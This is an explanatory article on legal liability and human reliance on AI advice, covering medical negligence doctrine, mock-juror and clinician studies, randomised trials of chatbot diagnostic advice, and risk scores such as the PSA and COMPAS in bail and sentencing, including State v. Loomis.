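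Under the learned intermediary doctrine in US law, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. If courts apply the doctrine to diagnostic AI, a developer that has disclosed its product's weaknesses could have a defence against a claim that it failed to warn, and the patient would have more reason to sue the doctor. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can judge the product, which is reasonable for a drug with known side effects but less so for software whose error rate at the doctor's own hospital nobody has measured.

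Some critics say that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal cost of errors by systems they did not design or choose. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but concerns compensation more than reputation. There are few cases to test it against. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

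### Whether a doctor must defer to a better machine

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) asks whether a doctor in England breaches the duty of care by refusing to defer to a machine that outperforms the average physician. Under the Bolam test, set in a 1957 case, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In the 1997 Bolitho case, the House of Lords added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Doctors therefore cannot defend themselves indefinitely by showing that their profession agrees to ignore a better technology.

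Legal scholars have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use machines that are demonstrably better. Berz argues that such a duty requires more than better statistics. The machine must also have regulatory approval, suit the patient and be endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why it produced a particular result. If these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the advice must give a reason beyond unease.

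Berz reasons that a machine that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor in court, and that good overall accuracy can hide poor results for patients who have rare conditions or belong to groups underrepresented in the training data. The point about patients is stronger because it gives a doctor a specific reason to doubt the advice in a given case. The point about the individual doctor is less convincing as a defence because the law holds every doctor to a common standard and few can show that they outperform the software.

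The requirement of an explanation is also open to question. Berz suggests tools such as heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the result. Sánchez objects that such explanations are after-the-fact approximations, that different methods can contradict each other, and that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping anyone spot errors. A doctor could then have a duty to follow wrong advice because it came with a plausible picture. Doctors also already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. It isn't obvious why a thoroughly tested AI that reads images should have to meet a stricter standard.

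Berz gives the example of a doctor who follows the AI and orders no further tests because an endorsed tool has failed to flag a brain tumour. Because the tool is endorsed, the doctor's decision would normally count as reasonable practice. The endorsement would protect the doctor less if the tool was not meant for such a patient or if other evidence pointed to a tumour. Where the possible harm is grave, the doctor may need to make further checks simply because the tool's result is unexplained.

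Berz also advises hospitals to keep records of the AI's output and how the doctor interpreted it. In one industrial noise case, the court looked more favourably on a worker's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out legally required noise assessments. A hospital that deletes its software's output could be in the same position as that employer.

Another approach, which Berz cites from Hacker and Holweg (2026), is to divide liability along the AI supply chain according to each party's technical influence, control and contribution to the risk. This could make a developer pay for a defect that no radiologist could have noticed. But those contributions would be difficult to measure when nobody can say exactly why the software failed. Berz also thinks such a broad change would probably need legislation.

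### How mock jurors judged a missed diagnosis

In the United States, juries decide many of the malpractice claims that reach trial. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors might respond to AI evidence. Each of the 1,334 US adults they recruited read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants then answered one question, which Cheng and Shroff (2025) quote in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no counted as siding with the patient.

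The researchers randomly assigned some participants to learn the AI's false omission rate (the share of its all-clears that are wrong) and others to learn its false discovery rate (the share of its positive findings that are wrong). The percentages below, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, are the shares of participants who sided with the patient.

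| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality considerably more harshly when an AI had found it than when no AI was used. When the AI missed it too, they were more lenient than with no AI, but not by a statistically significant amount. Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist substantially in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case it made a difference of only six or seven percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group.

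In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein uses the term "AI penalty" for the extra blame jurors place on a radiologist who dismisses a correct AI finding. He thinks it may arise because people imagine that AI is "magic" and gets everything right. That may be part of the explanation, but some extra blame is reasonable because the warning gave the radiologist another chance to prevent the injury. However, jurors do not see how many false warnings the same radiologist has rightly dismissed.

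Error rates can supply that background, but they are easy to misread. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 brain scans show a bleed, and that a program finds ten of them and raises ten false alarms. Half of its positive findings are wrong, and so are about 1% of its all-clears. These match the two error rates in the experiment, yet the program misses half of all bleeds. A defence lawyer could truthfully tell jurors that only about 1% of its all-clears are wrong, and leave them thinking that a bleed it missed must have been almost invisible.

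The 50% figure is just as awkward, because it makes the program seem unreliable even though it means that a patient with a positive finding has an even chance of bleeding in the brain. That chance is a strong reason for the radiologist to look again, but participants who learned the figure were much less likely to side with the patient. An expert witness would also need to give jurors the program's sensitivity and the frequency of bleeds.

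### One reading or two

The same group then changed the radiologist's behaviour and kept the AI's finding the same. In a study published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly marked the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

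In one version of the story, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when the radiologist read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

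Unlike in the single reading, the radiologist in the double reading looks twice and forms an opinion before the AI can influence it. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered to participants, and it did not test whether patients are better off. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that the best way to find out is to have radiologists interpret the same cases under different workflows. Reading every scan twice would use up much of the time that hospitals hope to save with AI.

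Baird told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI, because disagreeing will be used against them if they are wrong. Patients then undergo extra scans and tests, which bring worry and cost. Following AI may also protect doctors in treatment decisions. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports, from an experiment with 2,000 US adults, that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many think.

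All of these experiments are vignette studies, in which people respond to a short written story. Real jurors hear experts from both sides, may see the scan, and discuss the case with each other before reaching a verdict. They also have to decide whether the error caused the injury. The weaker effect of error rates in the lung-cancer case shows that results can depend heavily on the story. Vignettes are good at isolating the effect of one fact, but that effect could be much larger or smaller in a courtroom. The findings may still be useful to lawyers, since most malpractice cases settle out of court and a settlement depends partly on how each side expects a jury to react.

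### Where blame goes when the AI cannot bear it

The radiology experiments asked only about the radiologist, so participants could not blame the hospital, the developer or the AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead asked 199 US adults to divide the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four cases, in which generative AI had played a part in a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or the loss of business data. The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI.

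Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once, for a total of 97 such judgments. The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame ends up with the user or the victim. How often this happened depends on where the blame should have gone.

Suppose that a participant first assigns 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, its share should rise to 55%. By that standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments (73%): to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. But the participant might simply scale up the other three shares until they add up to 100%, which gives the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. If this does not count as leakage,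 the figure falls to 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (It leaves out two judgments that had blamed only the AI.)

The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame onto users and victims, because scaling up everyone's share involves no judgment about who deserves more. The higher figure shows how often the company avoids some of the AI's share, which matters to whoever has to pay instead. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim collect full compensation from any negligent company or user, which would help when the user has no money.

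None of the four cases was medical, and nobody has yet run the experiment with a radiologist in it. In a radiology case the user would be the radiologist, and the patient, who only lay still for a scan, would have done little that a juror could fault. Any leaked blame would probably fall more on the radiologist than on the patient. That blame might be greater than in the experiment, because a radiologist has professional duties that an ordinary chatbot user does not, or smaller, because jurors may see a hospital as the more natural party to pay.

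### How physicians see their position

Doctors already expect to be blamed. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians about a mock AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The doctor quoted in the title felt more comfortable prescribing after consulting a specialist and documenting it. Another had testified in a malpractice case in which a physician followed a colleague's opinion against professional guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The witness expected courts to treat AI advice the same way.

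All but one of the physicians said they would make an initial decision and check it against guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation. This is much like the double reading that mock jurors preferred, but the physicians were describing how they would use a hypothetical tool. The researchers recruited some of them through their own contacts, and none of the interviews concerned imaging, so radiologists who use AI every day may think differently.

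The physicians also worried about the record the software would keep. Their hospital systems already make them click to confirm that they have read certain drug warnings, and each click becomes part of the medical record. They did not know whether opening an AI recommendation would count the same way. One wanted to correct the tool's mistakes but feared what would happen if a patient sued after the doctor had ticked a feedback box. Another would avoid the feedback feature and email the medical director instead. If many doctors do the same, the developer will not hear about errors through that feature.

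## Chatbot advice to doctors: the randomised trials

A hospital can count how often a sepsis alert or a mark on a mammogram is wrong. Errors are harder to count with a chatbot because it answers almost any medical question, in fluent prose and with reasons, and doctors choose when to consult it and how to question it. Since late 2023, several research groups have run randomised trials to find out what doctors do with the answers.

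### A trial with planted errors

In the summer of 2025, a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, read recommendations from GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle and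 clinically significant, but ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. On the part of the score for the most likely diagnosis, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%.

The raw gap in the overall score, which is one average subtracted from the other, is 11.6 percentage points. The researchers also report an adjusted gap, which comes from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. It is 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 8.3 to 19.7. A common model of this type is the mixed-effects model, which allows for some cases being harder and some doctors being better than others. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used one for an American trial.

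Suppose that doctors with sound advice score 90% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, and that being in the flawed-advice group lowers scores by 14 points on both. If half the cases completed with sound advice are easy, that group averages 75%. If 58% of the cases completed in the flawed-advice group are easy, that group averages 63.4%. The raw gap is then 11.6 points, although the true effect is 14. The raw gap would also understate the effect if the flawed-advice group had slightly better doctors, which can easily happen by chance with 22 people in each group.

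The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of a planted error, because it is averaged over six cases and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some doctors who never read the bad advice.

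Because of the marking scheme, the 14 points are also not comparable with results from trials that spread the marks more evenly. According to the registry entry, the most accurate top diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative earned nine, and each correct finding for or against a diagnosis earned one. A doctor who accepts one wrong diagnosis therefore loses most of the marks for that case. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), a plan registered in April 2025, had given the top diagnosis only two points. The heavier weighting is defensible, since a patient's treatment depends on the diagnosis rather than the reasoning behind it.

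### The missing control groups

Both groups in this trial had a chatbot, so it measured the effect of bad advice compared with good advice. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot needs to compare doctors who have one with doctors who don't. The same team had made that comparison in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Of the 58 Pakistani physicians who completed it, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The flawed-advice group's 73.3% and this 42.6% come from different doctors in separate trials, with no randomisation between the two conditions, so they can't show that even a chatbot that is wrong half the time is better than none.

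Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have had the same effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken textbook entry or hears a mistaken opinion from a colleague will also do worse than one who gets correct information. On this view, the trial confirmed that misinformation misleads doctors, but did not show that they defer to advice because it comes from a machine.

An additional control group would settle this. Its members would read the same flawed text but believe that a human specialist had written it. If their scores fell just as far, the chatbot label would have made no difference. If they fell less, the rest of the fall in the chatbot group would be due to trust in the machine. Another group with no advice at all would show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* offers some evidence on this. It describes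 a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

The objection is a good one against the label "automation bias", at least if the term is meant to name a cause, but it weakens the practical finding less. These doctors had been trained to look for a chatbot's mistakes, and they still missed many that were there to be found. The cause matters for what a hospital should do next. If doctors trust chatbots too much, it can teach them to trust chatbots less, but that lesson will not help much if they are bad at spotting plausible errors from any source. Rodman and Zwaan have also argued, according to *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, that researchers should ask whether the doctor and the AI together reason better than the doctor alone.

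### A traffic light for advice

The Lahore team's next trial tested whether two cues could reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice contained planted errors in three cases for every physician, and half the physicians also saw the cues.

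The registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the cues were to work. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, to remind the doctor that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation had a coloured light beside it. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour: red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

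Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be anything from trivial to about as large as the harm in the 2025 trial. Because the physicians saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped. A general accuracy figure takes almost no effort to display, whereas the light needs three more models to check every answer.

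A bigger doubt is how the light would perform in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so a competent model reading the case afresh had a good chance of noticing them. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own. One of the three raters was from the same family as the model that gave the advice, and all three may tend to make the same mistakes as that model, in which case the light could be green when the advice is wrong. A test on errors that ChatGPT had made on its own would be more convincing.

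Even so, a rating may be better than asking the chatbot to explain its advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and found that explanations can increase trust but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations. A rating light that changes from case to case at least shows the doctor which cases to spend time checking.

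### Good advice that doctors did not use

The opposite failure appeared in a trial by Goh and colleagues, run in November and December 2023, when chatbots were new to many doctors. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either conventional resources alone or GPT-4 as well. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without, and the adjusted difference of two points could easily be due to chance. When the researchers ran GPT-4 on the same cases without a doctor, its median score was 92%.

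Transcripts survive for 22 of the 25 doctors who had access to the chatbot, and all 22 used it. Some presumably saw a correct diagnosis and kept their own, which is under-reliance. Others may never have seen one, because they wrote their own questions, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the prompt that produced the 92%. The trial does not show how much each problem contributed. Doctors who reject good answers need a better sense of how reliable the chatbot is, while those who get poor answers need training or a ready-made prompt.

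Training may explain part of the much larger gain in Lahore, though the doctors there also started from a lower score and so had more room to improve. They also did worse than the model, which by itself scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. But LUMS, the Lahore university, reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi says these involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Doctors who always deferred to the chatbot would have done worse in those cases. Doctors with calibrated trust would have relied on their own judgement there and deferred in most of the other cases, but neither trial found a group that did so.

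### MAI-DxO and the cost of each error

GPT-4 is now several generations old. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, in Science and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). An earlier version appeared in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). MAI-DxO runs a language model in several roles, with separate ones for asking questions, ordering tests and challenging the conclusions. It begins with a short description of the patient and has to request everything else, whereas the doctors in Goh's trial received the history and test results at the start.

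Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). On 325 more ordinary cases of patients admitted through an emergency department, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5 with a short, plain prompt solved 78.9% of the difficult cases without Microsoft's orchestration.

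No specialists took part in the test, although they would normally handle the journal cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that the exchanges took place in writing, that the simulation could make up a test result when the file had none, and that clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. These limits are reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they are too small to account for a gap of 47 points. The comparison also leaves out doctors who receive MAI-DxO's advice and decide whether to take it.

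A rough calculation shows why that decision becomes more awkward as the AI improves. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 36% of difficult cases right. With AI advice, the doctor rejects 10% of correct recommendations and half of incorrect ones, and uses their own diagnosis instead.

| Cases in 100 where the AI is right | Right answers the doctor loses by rejecting good advice | Right answers the doctor gains by rejecting bad advice |
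|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| 83 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 95 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

When the AI is right half the time, the doctor's scepticism clearly helps. At MAI-DxO's accuracy, the same doctor does slightly more harm than good, and at 95% accuracy, almost all the mistakes the doctor could influence come from rejecting good advice. The calculation assumes that the doctor is equally good at the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If doctors are better at the cases an AI gets wrong, as the Lahore results suggest they sometimes are, their review remains useful at higher levels of AI accuracy.

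Wrong recommendations that doctors accept have become rare, but each one is still as dangerous for the patient and may be harder to catch, because people monitor reliable systems poorly. However, a hospital that trains its staff only against over-reliance will address a shrinking part of the problem.

A JAMA essay, summarised by Medical Economics, argues more radically that a supervising physician could make care worse, because where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. Goh's trial and the Lahore access trial both fit that pattern, but both used written cases in which someone else had already examined the patient and recorded what mattered. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which will give better evidence of whether AI keeps its advantage beyond written cases.

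### Doctor first or AI first

If doctors anchor on the AI's answer, an obvious remedy is to have them commit to their own first. Physicians say they prefer to work this way, and mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who read a scan before seeing the AI's result. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this order improves diagnosis.

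One trial gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that had been instructed to collaborate with them. In one arm, the doctor read the AI's analysis before answering. In the other, the doctor wrote down an answer, pasted it into the chat with the case, and then kept or revised it. In both arms, the system could also list where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

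Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Doctors who answered first scored 75% without AI, which served as the baseline, and 82% after revising their answers with it. The three-point difference between the groups could be chance, but the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 16. So the trial doesn't support the idea that doctors diagnose better when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis.

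However, the trial did not test safety, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice. Answering first is supposed to protect doctors against bad advice, but the advice was mostly good, so there was little to protect against. In 8% of the doctor-first cases, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell after the doctor consulted the AI, while in 36% it rose. Some of the rise may have come from looking at the case a second time.

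The trial also found that the doctor's view influenced the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses, even though the model had instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the doctor-first cases, against 3% of the AI-first ones. A second opinion influenced by the first is much less useful, particularly to a doctor who is wrong. The simple fix is for the doctor to record an answer where the AI cannot read it until the AI has produced its own.

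The system failed to display the critique in 10% of doctor-first cases. Even so, both workflows beat the baseline, whereas ordinary GPT-4 had shown no significant benefit in Goh's trial, which used the same six cases and marking scheme. Everett and colleagues attribute the better result to the design, but the doctors were also more used to chatbots by then, so the design may explain only part of it.

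Neither order may be available when software advises during the appointment itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that makes suggestions while the doctor is still gathering information and forming hypotheses, so the doctor has no finished opinion to write down beforehand. The study found signs of over-reliance.

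### What the patient's record shows

The researchers in these trials could see what the chatbot had told each doctor. Goh and colleagues saved the transcripts, except for three lost to technical faults. Everett and colleagues collected transcripts from every participant and found that six had not followed the instructions. For its follow-up, the Lahore team wrote or approved the advice in advance, so every doctor who opened the panel saw the same text.

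A doctor can ask a chatbot a question on a phone, read the answer and enter only the diagnosis in the patient's notes. Goh and colleagues observed in 2024 that many US health systems already offered doctors a chatbot that complied with privacy law, often with little or no training. A hospital with its own chatbot can keep logs, but an investigator who starts from the patient's notes will not know to look for them unless the notes mention the chatbot. None of these trials examined whether doctors would mention it, and the physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed were wary of leaving evidence that they had seen an AI's advice.

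Suppose a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis and the notes do not mention a chatbot. The doctor may have made the mistake alone, copied it from the chatbot, or overruled a chatbot that was right. The notes would look the same in all three cases. If the mistake came from the chatbot, the hospital that supplied it and the company that built it should explain what went wrong, but nobody will ask them, and only the doctor will be held accountable. The same error may also affect other patients because nobody has reported it.

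A useful record of a chatbot's advice would have to include the doctor's question, the full answer, the model's version and the time. Asking the chatbot again afterwards will not establish what it told the doctor. Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different diagnoses to different participants for the same case, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time of an inquiry.

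A record of a doctor's consultation with an AI would be even more useful if it included the doctor's opinion from beforehand. Everett and colleagues needed the doctors' earlier answers to identify the 8% of cases in which doctors did worse after consulting the AI. The final answers alone would have made those doctors look as if they had been wrong from the start.

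## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A risk score usually reaches a judge in a written report that both sides' lawyers can read, whereas a doctor can consult a chatbot without leaving a record. The judge must then give reasons for the decision. The file therefore shows both the advice and the outcome, but not whether the judge would have decided differently without the score, and much of the legal argument about these tools is about that question.

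A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again. Both compare the defendant with earlier defendants who had similar records.

### A published points table

The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool, from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Its nine factors cover the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including missed court dates. Race and gender are not among them. The tool gives one score for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety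 Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each, and these are the ones for a new arrest:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
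| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

A 22-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed court date gets seven points, which gives a risk score of 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. At 23, the same person with the same record would get five points and a score of 4. A defence lawyer can check this arithmetic and can also object to the number of points given to each factor. For example, a pending charge is only an accusation, but it adds three times as many points as a felony conviction. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts that use the tool to show the defendant's result on every factor.

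Each court system has to adopt its own Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores from the points table to conditions of release, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains. Two counties could both give a defendant a score of 5 and recommend different conditions.

### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, now part of equivant. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The R Street Institute (2023) lists the broad categories COMPAS considers, such as criminal history, substance use, family and employment, but the company does not publish the details. Nobody outside the company can calculate the 22-year-old's COMPAS score by hand, or say how much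 being a year older would change it.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known challenge to this secrecy is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

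Loomis's presentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It also included a caution that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

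Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. He said he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS predicts the behaviour of groups. Finally, he objected that the tool took his gender into account.

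The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could have corrected any mistakes because he had seen his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers behind them. The sentence was individual because the score was only one of several factors. Using gender made the predictions more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. The first answer is the weakest, because Loomis could have disputed the report's count of 12 previous arrests but not how much those arrests added to his score.

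The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but they may use it to help judge whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. Even then, the score may not be the "determinative factor", and judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings that the tool's developer has kept its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk. It must also warn that nobody has validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that the developer did not design it for sentencing.

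### Whether a score was determinative

The main evidence that COMPAS had not determined Loomis's sentence came from the sentencing judge, who said at a later hearing that without the score the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He may have been right, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was guessing what he would have done without the score, after the defendant had challenged his decision, and the score could have influenced him without his noticing.

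The requirement of independent support does little to solve this. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a long record raises the score and also gives the judge a separate reason for a harsh sentence. A judge who chose prison because of the score could nearly always list enough other factors to satisfy an appeal court. The limits also overlap, because when a defendant faces either probation or prison, deciding that he is too dangerous to supervise in the community is deciding to imprison him.

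In a concurring opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. (Reliance also matters in European data-protection law, where the test is whether a decision drew strongly on a score.) Few transcripts will show whether a judge considered a score or relied on it. PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County where the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defence asked for release without payment. The court commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the PSA. The *Loomis* limits did not apply to him because they concern sentencing, but scores probably matter most in cases like this one, where the other reasons are evenly balanced and even a factor with little weight can decide the outcome.

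The warnings are unlikely to change much. Loomis's report already cautioned against using the scores to decide on prison, and the judge still cited the scores when he ruled out probation. The court's new list of warnings is longer, but it is the same for every defendant, so a judge who reads that studies have raised questions about minority offenders' scores does not learn whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should be a 6. Justice Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would give an appeal court more to review, although a busy judge could reuse the same paragraph in every case.

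### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial can show how often scores change decisions, even though no one can tell from a single case whether the score changed the decision. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing there, a commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them. In the other half they received neither, though the researchers could still calculate what the recommendation would have been.

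*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The paper's counts give the following rates of agreement.

| Recommendation | Commissioner agreed without seeing it | Commissioner agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| All cases | 70% | 76% |

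Showing commissioners the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. Their decisions matched it three times out of four, as the last column shows, but they would have made most of those decisions without seeing it, so the match rate alone overstates the score's influence. If the recommendation never pushed anyone in the opposite direction, it changed about one decision in 18, and about one in 13 of the decisions that matched it.

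In those cases the score was determinative in the ordinary sense of the word. But the commissioners could have defended each decision by citing the charge and the defendant's record, and nobody can tell which cases they were. The same difficulty arises with COMPAS and in sentencing, though the numbers do not apply there.

### Whether decisions improved

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But 28% of all defendants in the group with scores were arrested again before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the group without. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days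 in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

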